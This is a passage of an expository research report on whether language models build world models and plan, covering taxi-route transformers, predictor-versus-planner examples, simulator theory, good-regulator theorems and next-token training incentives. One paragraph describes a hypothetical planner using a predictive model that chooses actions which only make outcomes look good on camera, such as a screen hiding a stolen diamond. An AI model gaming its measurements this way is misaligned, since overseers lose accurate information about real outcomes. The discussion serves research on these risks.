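A network with a perfect map might still make occasional mistakes. To test whether this explained the impossible turns, the researchers took correct rides and changed moves at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these rides was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the network's rides.

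The networks also handled detours badly when the researchers replaced some of their moves with other legal ones. Replacing 1% of moves at random reduced the share of the shortest-path network's rides that were valid from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 8%. The random-walk network was much more robust. With 75% of its moves replaced at random, 74% of its rides were still valid. That share fell to 51% when each replacement was the legal move to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

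MIT's news article about the study, *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, extends the conclusion to generative AI in general, a broader claim than the study supports. Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two Othello networks from earlier work. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both parts of the distinction test, while the one trained on championship games scored zero on compression.

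### Inside the random-walk network

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same random-walk network, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. For each intersection, they averaged the residual stream over many visits and subtracted the overall average to get a direction, or code, for that intersection. At layer 18, they could use these codes to identify 99.6% of intersections in at least nine visits out of ten.

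The probe used by Vafa and colleagues had already recovered the current intersection 99% of the time, so this result alone couldn't settle the dispute. Beckmann and colleagues also had to show that the network uses the codes. They placed the taxi at an intersection X, one move from its destination, and chose another intersection T that was also one move away but in a different direction. They then edited the residual stream h at layer 11:

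h′ = h + 1.5 u(T) − 1.5 u(X)

where u(T) and u(X) are the codes for the two intersections. If the network uses its represented position, it should now choose the move that leads from T to the destination. In 200 test scenes, it did so 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when they used the codes of random intersections.

A map must include the streets between intersections as well as the intersections themselves. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the code for one intersection, gave the network a move, and measured which of the 4,516 codes grew most. The code for the correct next intersection grew most on 76.6% of the 8,934 streets they tested and was among the top five on 93.3%. In a second test, they trained linear probes to identify the next intersection from the network's activity during ordinary rides. The probes were right 89.2% of the time, even for starting intersections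 left out of their training.

The network also keeps track of its position as it drives. When Beckmann and colleagues erased the position codes from earlier points in rides of about 30 moves, they could decode the current intersection only 14.8% of the time, down from 99.8%. Keeping the codes for the last six positions brought accuracy back up to 91.7%, and erasing the codes for the earlier moves had almost no effect. So the network mostly works out where it is from its recent positions rather than by retracing the whole route.

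By the definitions used here, these experiments show readable state, dynamics and use. The evidence for use is strongest for the position, because the researchers tested how editing the position affected the network's choice of move, but tested the street edit only for its effect on the network's next internal state.

### How a network with a map gets lost

There are more intersections than dimensions in the residual stream, so the codes for intersections have to overlap. Most of the variation between codes lies in only 244 dimensions, and the angle between a code and its nearest neighbour averages 48°. So when the network represents one intersection, it also partly activates the codes for others. Usually the correct code is strong enough that this doesn't matter.

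Intersections with the same legal moves also tend to have similar codes, so if the network confuses two of them, its next move is often still legal. It can then work out its true position from its earlier positions.

Beckmann and colleagues found that the network makes impossible turns mainly on rides unlike those in training. The rides used to draw the map had a median distance of 32 moves between start and destination, compared with 9 in training. At some points in these rides, the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. In similar rides the researchers generated, such points made up 5.4% of the total but accounted for 57% of the impossible turns. In training they had made up 0.1%. The network's code for the true position weakens at these points, and activity from other codes can make the network output a move that would be legal somewhere else.

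To check this, they weakened the position code and added noise in rides that were going well, and the network began to make impossible turns. They also tried repairs on rides that were about to fail. In one common kind of failure, a code that overlaps with the correct one had become stronger. Removing the noise from the position code then cut the probability of an illegal move by 80%.

Overlap doesn't explain every failure. In 29% of the impossible turns, the strongest wrong code had almost nothing in common with the correct one, because the true position had nearly disappeared. Strengthening the correct code worked better for these turns, removing 75% of the probability on illegal turns.

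Finally, Beckmann and colleagues added the code for the true intersection after every move:

| Test | Before | With position reinforced |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an impossible turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Successful rides with forced detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.52 | 0.69 |

This repair gives the network its correct position, which it had been getting wrong. The improvement shows that the rest of the network works better with the correct position, but not that the network could have computed that position unaided. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so a weak position code is only part of the problem.

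The diagnosis also changes how we should interpret the compression test. In the 146 pairs of routes that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, the network represented the correct shared corner at the end of both routes, even in the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors arose later, during the continuations. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination from at most 4 moves away to at least 61, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

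Part of this fall could come from the strictness of the test. With 30 continuations of about 85 moves each, all of the roughly 2,550 moves have to pass. A network that failed on one move in a thousand, independently each time, would pass only about 8% of such pairs. But the network also made illegal moves more often, with the rate rising from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand.

The same diagnosis may explain why the control with random errors produced a cleaner map. That control changed isolated moves in otherwise correct rides. A network that loses track of its position may continue as if it were somewhere else, and the drawing program would then add a street to wherever the remaining moves fit best. But unfamiliar distances can't be the whole explanation. Vafa and colleagues also drew maps from rides with starting points and destinations distributed as in training. Over 95% of these rides were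 valid, but the rest still implied impossible streets.

### The goal compass

Choosing a turn takes more than knowing which turns are legal. Beckmann and colleagues found that the network also represents the direction from the taxi's current intersection to its destination. They sorted moments in the rides into 16 sectors by this direction, averaged the network's activity in each sector, and found a plane in the residual stream where the angle gives the direction. They call this the goal compass, and its median error on new rides was 18°.

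Setting the compass to a chosen direction made the taxi drive that way. Over the next 12 moves, its course differed from the chosen direction by a median of 18°. Removing the compass left at least 99.5% of moves legal, but the taxi often failed to arrive:

| Moves from start to destination | Arrivals with compass | Arrivals without compass |
|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 100% | 68% |
| 7–11 | 100% | 54% |
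| 12–17 | 99% | 38% |
| 18–32 | 94% | 23% |

Removing a random plane of the same size made almost no difference. The network therefore has at least partly separate mechanisms for keeping to the streets and for heading towards the destination.

It may seem odd that a network trained on aimless walks has a compass. But the sequence gives the walk's endpoint in advance, and this changes the probability of each move. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* gives the exact probabilities for random walks on an open grid. If the endpoint is d blocks due east and the walk has τ steps left, they are

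P(east) = ¼(1 + d/τ)²
P(west) = ¼(1 − d/τ)²
P(north) = P(south) = ¼(1 − d²/τ²)

If the endpoint is six blocks east and ten steps are left, the next step goes east with probability 0.64 and west with probability 0.04. With 60 steps left, the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.20. Manhattan's streets are less regular, and the network isn't given the walk's length, but moves towards the endpoint are still more likely on average. An accurate predictor therefore has to take the endpoint's direction into account, even if it never compares routes.

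The network can also produce more direct routes than it usually does. Beckmann and colleagues found another direction in the residual stream that controls how much the taxi wanders. Changing it shortened successful rides from an average of 3.72 times the length of the shortest path to 1.26 times, but the share of all rides that reached their destination fell from 95% to 89%.

Neither team tested whether any of the networks represents two possible routes and chooses between them by comparing where they lead or how long they are. A taxi could reach its destination by comparing routes, but it could also do so by repeatedly choosing a legal turn in roughly the right direction. The compass experiments show that the represented direction affects the choice of turn. (Whether following such a compass could count as planning is a separate question.)

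### Changing what the network learns

Beckmann and colleagues also examined the other two taxi networks and two smaller ones from a later study. In this table, an intersection counts as identified if its code gives the right answer in at least 90% of visits, and the detours force the network's least likely legal move:

| Training | Intersections identified | Next intersection found by probe | Rides without an impossible turn | Successful rides with detours |
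|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walks, large network | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, small network | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Random walks, small network, also predicts its next internal state | 99.9% | 94.8% | 97.3% | 78.5% |

The two networks trained on shortest paths have a working compass but, by these measures, a poor map, so the internal evidence mostly supports the original conclusion about them. These measures may underestimate the map, because a different kind of probe identified intersections in the shortest-path network much more accurately (92% against 54%). But that probe's directions were less effective for moving the taxi's represented position.

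A likely reason for the difference is that random walks include many turns that an efficient driver would never make, so predicting them requires knowing more streets. The amount of training doesn't explain it, because the network trained on noisy shortest paths was the same size as the large random-walk network and processed more tokens, about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion.

In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in small grids. They trained one network to predict random walks and others to produce shortest paths. When they erased the activity at earlier direction tokens from layer 8 onwards, the random-walk network still completed loops of 4 to 12 steps perfectly, so it had already stored its position elsewhere. The shortest-path networks depended on those tokens through all 12 layers.

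The training objective can also encourage a more consistent map. Next-token training alone doesn't require a transformer to summarise the past at each position. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) adds a training objective that encourages this. A second, much smaller network, needed only during training, receives the transformer's final internal state at one position and the next token, and predicts the transformer's internal state at the next position. The transformer learns to make this prediction easier as well as to predict tokens.

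If a model perfectly predicted both the next token's probabilities and, given that token, its own next internal state, its internal states would have to be belief states, meaning each would contain everything about the past that matters for the future. Each state would give the probabilities for the next token, and the state and that token would together determine the next state, which would give the probabilities for the token after that, and so on.

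Teoh and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training on the same random walks through Manhattan. The method raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of valid rides with 75% random detours from 85% to 95%. The map drawn from the network's rides had fewer false streets, and most of its errors were local. These scores aren't comparable with the original ones, because the networks trained for six passes through the data instead of one, and the destinations were at most 50 moves away instead of 100. When Beckmann and colleagues used the original tests, next-state training improved the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.56 and detour success by one percentage point. It had a clearer effect on how well a probe could recover the streets.

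Predicting several tokens ahead also raised detour success to 95%, but it can create false connections. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, show this with two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, training a simple model to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the link from A to D. That link never appeared in the training data. They report that tying the predictions to the model's later internal states reduced such shortcuts and made the model more robust, including on the Manhattan routes.

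### What outputs and internals can each establish

Behavioural tests can show how reliably a network does a task and where it fails. Someone who needs directions during roadworks should avoid a network that fails under detours, whatever map it contains. Vafa and colleagues say a network recovers the map only if it accepts all valid continuations and no invalid ones. The random-walk network fails that test, and finding a map inside it doesn't change this.

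But a network may make an impossible turn because it has no map or because it has lost its place, and the turn alone doesn't show which. Good scores can also be misleading. Early in training, a small random-walk network had a compression score of 0.40, although only 1.8% of its rides avoided impossible turns. It could pass the test by making the same wrong predictions after two routes to the same intersection.

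Internal tests can distinguish between these explanations, especially when researchers edit a representation and predict the result, but they can't establish how well the network will perform. The large random-walk network did about as well as the small one on most internal measures and better on the position edit, yet it lost its place nearly three times as often on difficult rides. Beckmann and colleagues had to study the failed rides to know what to look for inside the network, then edit its representations to find out why those rides had failed. Their results are good evidence that the random-walk network has a world model it can't use reliably, but much weaker evidence that the networks trained on shortest paths have one.

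## How does predicting an action differ from choosing it by its outcome?

The taxi network tends to turn towards its destination. It might do so because the turn leads there, or because the walks that ended there usually went that way. Choosing a turn by its outcome and predicting it from those walks can produce the same turn, but in other cases the two methods give very different results.

### Two questions at a fork

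Suppose a road divides into a coast road and an inland road. At the fork, 70% of drivers take the coast road, and 40% of those arrive on time. The other 30% go inland, and 90% of those arrive on time.

A predictor has to report the probability of each action a, given the history h:

P(a | h)

A planner has to find the action with the highest expected value:

choose the a that maximises Σ P(o | h, do(a)) U(o)

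The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the value of each outcome to the planner. The notation do(a), from the study of causation, means that the planner takes the action rather than seeing somebody take it.

If nothing else is known about a driver, the best prediction is a 70% chance of the coast road, which has an average loss of 0.61. A predictor that gave the inland road 90% because it is the better road would have a loss of 1.64. A planner who cares only about being on time would choose the inland road, assuming for the moment that the drivers' success rates apply to the planner too, because it offers a 90% chance of arriving on time, compared with 40% on the coast road.

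A car that chose roads at random according to the predictor's probabilities would be on time 55% of the time, the same as the drivers. If it always took the most probable road, it would be on time only 40% of the time. More data wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of 70% more precise.

The planner's choice also depends on what the planner values, which doesn't affect the prediction. If a sea view is worth 0.6 to the planner, the coast road is worth 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0, and the planner should take it. The other drivers haven't changed, so the right prediction is still 70%.

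### When observed frequencies mislead the planner

The planner assumed that the drivers' success rates would apply to anyone who took the same road. Suppose instead that slow drivers prefer the coast. These figures for 1,000 drivers have the same totals as before:

| | Took the coast road | On time | Went inland | On time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drivers | 600 | 180 (30%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Fast drivers | 100 | 100 (100%) | 280 | 266 (95%) |
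| All drivers | 700 | 280 (40%) | 300 | 270 (90%) |

The coast road is now better for both slow and fast drivers. The inland road has the better record only because nearly everyone who uses it drives fast. If speed is the only thing that affects both the choice of road and the time of arrival, sending all 1,000 drivers along the coast would get 56.6% of them there on time, and sending them all inland would get 48.5%.

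An observed action is evidence about the person who took it. When we see a driver take the coast road, the probability that the driver is slow rises from 62% to 86%. But deciding to take the coast road doesn't make a planner a slower driver. So P(on time | coast) is 0.4, while P(on time | do(coast)) is 0.566 for a planner who is as likely to be slow as anyone else.

The predictor is still correct to give a 70% chance that a driver takes the coast road, and a 40% chance that a driver seen on that road arrives on time. The error is using that 40% to choose a road. The planner could avoid it by comparing only drivers of the same speed, or by using data from drivers who chose their road by tossing a coin.

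The same problem would arise for a language model trained on these drivers' diaries. After the sentence "I took the coast road", it should assign a 40% probability to an on-time arrival, because the sentence is evidence about who is writing. The probability should be the same if the model generated the sentence itself, since it predicts the next words from its own earlier words just as it would from a diarist's.

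### Predicting people who plan

Now suppose a radio bulletin reports that a landslide has closed the coast road. Eighty percent of the drivers hear it and go inland. The rest choose as before, so the share taking the coast road falls to 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%.

A predictor that relied on past frequencies would still give 70%. If the road has never closed before, a predictor has to take some account of what the drivers want, where each road now leads and who has heard the news to arrive at 14%. It has to work out what the drivers will choose, or find a shortcut that gives the same answer.

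It is still predicting the drivers' choice rather than choosing a road for itself. If the bulletin is false and the coast road is open and almost empty, the right prediction remains 14%, because it depends on the drivers' aims and beliefs, and they believe the bulletin. A planner acts on its own aims and beliefs, so one that knows the coast road is clear might well take it.

### Where the planning happens

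The drivers in this example plan by comparing where the two roads lead and picking the one that gets them home. A diary records which road a driver chose, and a predictor can reproduce that choice without comparing the roads. For a single fork, the rule "after news of a closure, predict the other road" is enough. Similarly, a table of grandmasters' games contains the results of a lot of planning, although the table doesn't plan.

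The network's own computation might also involve planning. It would have to represent both roads and where they lead, evaluate those outcomes by the driver's aims, and set its probabilities accordingly. This would be unnecessary for a single fork. But Manhattan has thousands of intersections, and if any street could close and a driver could be heading anywhere, a list of rules for every case would be impossibly long. Comparing routes is then a more plausible way to predict well, though a rougher method might still achieve a low average loss. A language model can also spread the comparison over many tokens by writing out the likely outcome of taking each road before naming one.

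Finally, a program outside the network can do the planning. A navigation program could query a predictor for a car's arrival time by the coast road, query it again for the inland road, and pick the route with the earlier time. The program generates the alternatives, evaluates them and selects one. It needs the predictor only for the arrival times, which could come from a timetable instead.

Developers often use language models to predict the outcomes of possible actions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems in which a fixed language model predicts the next state and the reward, while a tree search explores branching sequences of actions. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) lists several related designs, including Imagine-then-Plan, which adjusts how many steps ahead it predicts.

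Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) go further in *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed* and use the world model for the whole decision. In 31 environments, they had language models check whether a given policy would work, propose actions and plan a policy. Success depended mostly on predicting a few critical steps correctly, and much less on the number of steps in the task. Combining these functions tended to make the results less stable. Planning in such a system involves both the network and the procedure around it, so the results don't show how much planning happens in any single run of the network.

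An outer program also misses whatever the predictor misses. If it compares the diarists' success rates, it will send cars inland in the example with slow drivers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses a related danger. A model that predicts what a security camera will show would predict the same picture whether a diamond stayed in its vault or a thief took it and put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. So a program that always picked the action with the most happy people in the predicted picture might pick one that only makes people look happy on camera.

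### Simulators, conditional predictions and models of planners

An influential account by janus, the writer quoted earlier, describes a language model as a simulator. In this account, the model resembles the laws of physics, which govern people and rocks alike and have no goals for either. A character in the text may have goals and make plans, but the network would continue the text of that character's enemy just as readily.

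The case for this view starts with the training data, whose writers had conflicting aims and often pursued them badly. Much of what they wrote, such as the year in a timestamp, wasn't a step towards any goal. And when the next token is uncertain, the best prediction spreads probability across the possible tokens, whereas a planner would normally choose the best action. So no single goal summarises an optimal predictor's outputs well. Hubinger and colleagues accept janus's related thesis that a predictor can be steered towards very different aims. Karvonen's chess network is consistent with this view, since shifting its estimate of the players' skill changed how well it played.

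The comparison with physics has a weakness, however. In the physical world, the laws act on a driver's brain, and that brain does the planning. A page of text doesn't contain the brain, so if anything works out what the driver will decide, it has to be the network. Calling the network a simulator doesn't explain how it does this.

Hubinger and colleagues picture a language model as having hidden states that correspond to parts of the world, along with a model of the "camera" that records them. The camera is the whole process that turns events into text on the internet and then into training data. They treat a prompt as an observation through this camera. The model infers which states of the world would most likely have produced the prompt, then predicts what else the camera would show.

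A model can also infer past events from later ones. If a prompt includes a report that someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the model can infer that the treasure was probably there yesterday. The inference depends on what information the model already has. If a prompt includes the news that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model with little information about him might infer that he had gone home to his family, while a model with the information that he grew up there might infer that there had been an earthquake. A user can only supply observations, which don't guarantee the facts they suggest. For example, the words "New York Times" above an article are evidence that it appeared there, but anyone could have typed them.

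This makes it possible to prompt a predictor for a good outcome, but its answer differs from a planner's. In the original fork example, with no difference between slow and fast drivers, 28% of all drivers take the coast road and arrive on time, and 27% go inland and arrive on time. Given a diary that ends in an on-time arrival, the predictor should therefore assign the coast road a probability of 28/55, or 51%. It still slightly favours the worse road because so many more people use it. A car that picked its roads with these probabilities would be on time about 65% of the time, compared with 90% for the planner.

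The taxi network's compass could work like this, since the network was predicting turns given where the walk ended and didn't need a preference for arriving there.

Hubinger and colleagues treat the idea that language models are predictive models as one hypothesis among several. The alternatives include a loose collection of rules of thumb and an agent that tries to minimise its own prediction error. They consider current language models "plausibly well-described" as predictive models. They also doubt that a capable model could represent only the author of a text, since what people write depends on their surroundings.

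A different position is that a good enough model of a planner itself plans. Suppose a network predicts drivers correctly for any layout of roads, any closures and any aims, including combinations that weren't in its training data. Its predictions change with the outcomes and their value, as a planner's choices would. If it makes these predictions by representing where the roads lead and comparing them by the driver's aims, it meets the full definition of planning used here, with the driver's aims in place of its own. In the same way, a person can work out the best move in a friend's chess game. And if a program carries out whatever action the network predicts, the action has the same effects regardless of whose aims it serves.

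This argument depends on whether the network compares outcomes. A network could predict what many planners will do from surface cues, such as how people usually describe the route they're about to take. That explanation becomes less plausible the more the network succeeds on unfamiliar combinations, but correct predictions alone can't show whether it compares outcomes.

Much of the disagreement between these positions is about words. Two people may agree that a network compared two roads on a driver's behalf, and expect the same things to happen, but one may say that the network planned and the other that the simulated driver did. Other vocabularies add to the confusion. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* has a table translating the language of simulators into that of predictive processing, a theory of the brain. In the table, a simulator becomes a generative model, and a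 predictive training loss becomes "minimization of predictive error".

Two disagreements are about facts. One is whether a network that predicts a planner compares represented outcomes or takes a shortcut. The other is whether the network has some aim that persists whoever it is predicting. An ideal simulator has none: if we change the driver's aim, the predicted road changes to suit the driver, and no preference of the network's remains. If a network's outputs leaned towards one result across characters with opposite aims, by more than the training text would lead us to expect, the simulator view would be missing something. (The incentives that training creates are a separate question.)

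### Does acting well require a world model?

So far we have asked whether a good predictor must plan. An older question is whether acting well depends on having a model. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) defined a model as a physical system with a "similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. For example, engineers tested a small model of the liner *Queen Mary* in a tank because that was cheaper than building several liners. Craik suggested that thought works the same way, letting us test a bridge in our heads before sending a train over a real one.

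In Craik's best-known passage, an organism carries a model of reality "and of its own possible actions", which it uses to try out alternatives and conclude which is best. Another of his examples, Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, used pulleys and levers to combine oscillations of different frequencies and calculate the height of the tide. It was an excellent model of the tides, but it had no model of possible actions, so a captain still had to decide when to sail.

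Craik offered his idea as a hypothesis. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove that a model is necessary for good regulation. Their regulator responds to a system, and the two together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, as measured by low entropy.

Suppose a heating system responds to the weather, and on cold days it sometimes uses a setting that brings the room to 20°C and sometimes one that brings it to 22°C. This system isn't optimal, because the room's temperature would vary less if the system always used the setting that gives whichever of the two temperatures is already more common overall. In an optimal system, every setting used in the same weather must therefore give the same temperature. The simplest optimal system uses one setting for each kind of weather. Its setting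 is then a function of the weather, which is why Conant and Ashby call the system a model.

This is a very weak kind of model. If the house is so well insulated that it stays at 20°C with the heating off, a heating system that is always off is optimal and counts as a model of the weather, although it responds to nothing. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other optimal regulators may not be models, but call these "unnecessarily complex". *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the regulator in the proof receives the state of the system directly, so a device that merely copied its input to its output could qualify without inferring anything.

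*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* then gives conditions under which a regulator does need a model. The regulator receives information in two stages, and it must store whatever it will need from the first stage before the second determines which decision it faces. For example, a driver might hear the traffic news in the morning but learn the day's destination only in the afternoon. If the destination is always home, the driver need only remember which way home is faster, but if it could be anywhere, with any deadline, the driver may need to remember everything the news implied about every road.

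Suppose the decisions a regulator could face are varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different choices in at least one of them. If the regulator always chooses optimally and stores as little as possible, it must store exactly its belief state, in some encoding. The reasoning resembles the earlier argument about causal states, with different choices in place of different futures.

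Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, count an agent as a good regulator if, from some starting states, it stays within acceptable limits indefinitely, as a thermostat might keep a room between 19°C and 25°C. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. These beliefs may be trivial, so the theorem also covers simple robots and simulated creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model. The observer supplies part of the interpretation, including the goal, so a different observer might attribute different beliefs to the same machine.

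### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result by requiring more of the agent. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its transition probabilities don't change over time. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

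Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can then calculate P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For a probability of 0.4 and a δ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.073 when n is 101 and 0.0073 when n is 10,001. Even an agent that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible one must encode this probability to within about 0.02 if it can handle goals of 10,001 steps. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. With n at 101 and δ at 0.1, the agent's estimate of a probability of 0.001 could be off by 0.0047, more than four times the probability itself, so the agent might know almost nothing about how likely the event is.

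Richens and colleagues extract the probabilities by making the agent choose between incompatible goals. At the fork, we could offer an agent a bet on 100 trips by the coast road. It can aim to be on time more than k times or at most k times, and its first action shows which it has chosen. An ideal agent would choose "more than 39" when k is 39 and "at most 40" when k is 40. This switch shows that trips by the coast road are on time about 40% of the time.

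A single choice of road reveals much less. If a driver goes inland, that shows the inland road gives a better chance of arriving on time, but the chances on the two roads could be 90% and 40% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that agents that only have to reach a goal with their next action don't need to encode the transition probabilities, even if they always choose optimally.

Another experiment tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

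The theorem covers only environments whose state the agent can fully observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of the state. More important for this question, Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". A table listing the best action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem. We could extract the environment's dynamics from the table, although it would never calculate anything from them. In this report's terms, the result shows that an outsider can recover state and dynamics from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses them.

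### Why the theorem doesn't run backwards

Richens and colleagues show that broad competence requires a world model. This doesn't imply that a system with a world model is competent or that it plans. Kelvin's machine is one counterexample. Another is a perfect model of both roads connected to a steering wheel that turns left or right on a coin toss. The system contains all the information a planner would need, but it arrives on time only 65% of the time.

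Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older kinds of inference. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Their own method derives a world model from a policy and a goal. Each method starts from two of the three, and a world model alone gives neither a policy nor a goal.

A system with a good world model can also fail their test of competence because it plans badly, so their method might miss knowledge that a probe would find. The random-walk taxi network, for example, had an accurate map but often lost track of its position on long rides.

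### Language models as environment simulators

Developers also use language models as practice worlds for other AI systems, which puts prediction and choice in separate machines. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) sets out the division of labour. At each step, an agent chooses an action a from the history h. The language model then predicts what the agent will observe next:

predicted observation ~ p(· | d, h, a)

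where d is a description of the environment. The model does its work after the agent has made its choice. World Labs describes planners as the inverse of systems like this, because a planner receives observations and outputs actions.

Alibaba's Qwen Team built a simulator of this kind in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026). It covers seven domains, including web search, software engineering and Android phones. If an agent taps "Buy Now" on a shopping page, the model predicts the checkout screen. If an agent tries to install a large program on a computer with only two gigabytes free, the model should predict that the download finishes and the installation then fails. The team trained the model on records of more than ten million interactions with real environments, and later used reinforcement learning to reward accurate simulations. So reinforcement learning can train a model to predict how an environment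 responds to actions, as well as to choose actions in it.

The team then used the simulator to train a separate, smaller agent. They created 4,000 imaginary environments modelled on OpenClaw, a platform for agents that handle tasks such as email and scheduling. An automatic checker rewarded the agent when it finished a task. These are its scores on two benchmarks afterwards:

| Simulator used to train the agent | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
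|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, a general language model | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 | 55.0 |

Training with the better simulator produced a better agent, though the simulator never chose the agent's actions. It supplied the outcomes, the checker evaluated them, and training changed the agent's later choices. In tree search, by contrast, a program runs the predictor before each decision. The trained agent no longer needs the simulator, and the scores don't show whether it compares outcomes when it acts or has only learned to favor better actions.

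A simulator can be more useful for training when it doesn't give the most likely response. The Qwen Team instructed its simulator to return incomplete results, so that agents had to keep looking. Search agents trained with such obstacles scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for agents trained on a live search engine. In other runs, the simulator presented invented worlds, where agents couldn't answer from memory and had to search.

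The problem of the slow drivers could arise here too. If the agents in the training records usually checked that a file existed before trying to open it, a simulator might learn that opening files nearly always works, and predict success for an agent that hadn't checked. A full description of the starting conditions should reduce this error, just as knowing a driver's speed does at the fork. The Qwen Team found that the simulator was less accurate and less useful for training when the starting conditions weren't described in enough detail, but they didn't test whether this error was the cause.

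The same network can also learn both to predict outcomes and to choose actions. When the team trained a model first to simulate environments and then to act in them, it did better on seven benchmarks for agents. They argue that an agent that can predict the response to an action before taking it can in principle do no worse than one that can't. That holds only if the agent uses its predictions well. The benchmark results show that learning to predict environments helps a network that is later trained as an agent, but they don't show that the network compares predicted outcomes when choosing an action.

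## Does training on prediction reward outputs for their consequences?

Training would push a network towards planning if the network's outputs affected its later scores. In ordinary next-token training, the outputs don't affect later scores, although the network's internal activity does.

### What the gradient rewards

Under teacher forcing, the network predicts each token from the recorded text before it, regardless of what it predicted at earlier positions. Suppose that at some point in the training text the next word is A in 60% of cases and B in 40%. After A, eight words are equally likely, while after B the next word is always the same. If the network's predictions could change the text, it could lower its later losses by making B more common.

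But the texts contain A 60% of the time regardless of the prediction, so the average loss on the following word stays at 0.6 × ln 8, or 1.25. Giving B a probability of 0.99 would raise the loss on the current word from 0.67 to 2.77. Training therefore never rewards an output for making later text easier to predict.

Internal activity is different because attention at later positions reads it. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and θᵢ the network's weights as it uses them at position i. (The weights are the same everywhere, but the notation keeps track of where each use has its effect.) The gradient that training follows is then

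Σᵢ ∂ℓᵢ/∂θᵢ + Σᵢ Σⱼ₎ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

where the inner sum in the second term runs over positions j later than i. The first term improves the prediction at each position. The second rewards work at one position that reduces the loss at later ones. So training can teach a network to compute something early because it will need it later, but what it rewards is always a better prediction of text that is already fixed.

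### Storing information for later

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much networks rely on the second term. They give two reasons why information at an early position may be useful later, which they call pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In pre-caching, the network computes something because it will help later, even if it is irrelevant now. With breadcrumbs, the features that help with the current prediction happen to help with later ones too. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" networks without the second term. A myopic network can still read its earlier activity, but training never rewards it for making that activity useful to later positions.

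The first experiment used a task that calls for pre-caching. At each position, a small transformer received a random number x and a switch. With the switch off, it only had to output x. With the switch on, it had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, which is much easier if it has already computed each sine when the number arrived. The normally trained networks did this. Even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, so that each stored sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed, the normal network's error was 0.10, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

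On ordinary text, the difference was much smaller. A normally trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28, and a myopic one reached 3.40. A model that couldn't read earlier positions at all reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context without any reward for pre-caching. Pre-caching mattered more in arithmetic, where the normal network multiplied seven-digit by four-digit numbers correctly 96% of the time and the myopic one 60%.

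Wu and colleagues also found that the gap on text grew with model size in the Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But they started from networks that had already been trained normally, so some of the gap may come from retraining weights that already relied on pre-caching.

Later work found a larger role for pre-caching in some settings. Rofin and colleagues trained tiny networks on simple children's stories and found a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. The myopic networks represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the normal ones. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracked a passage's position in the story, which depends on broader properties of the text.

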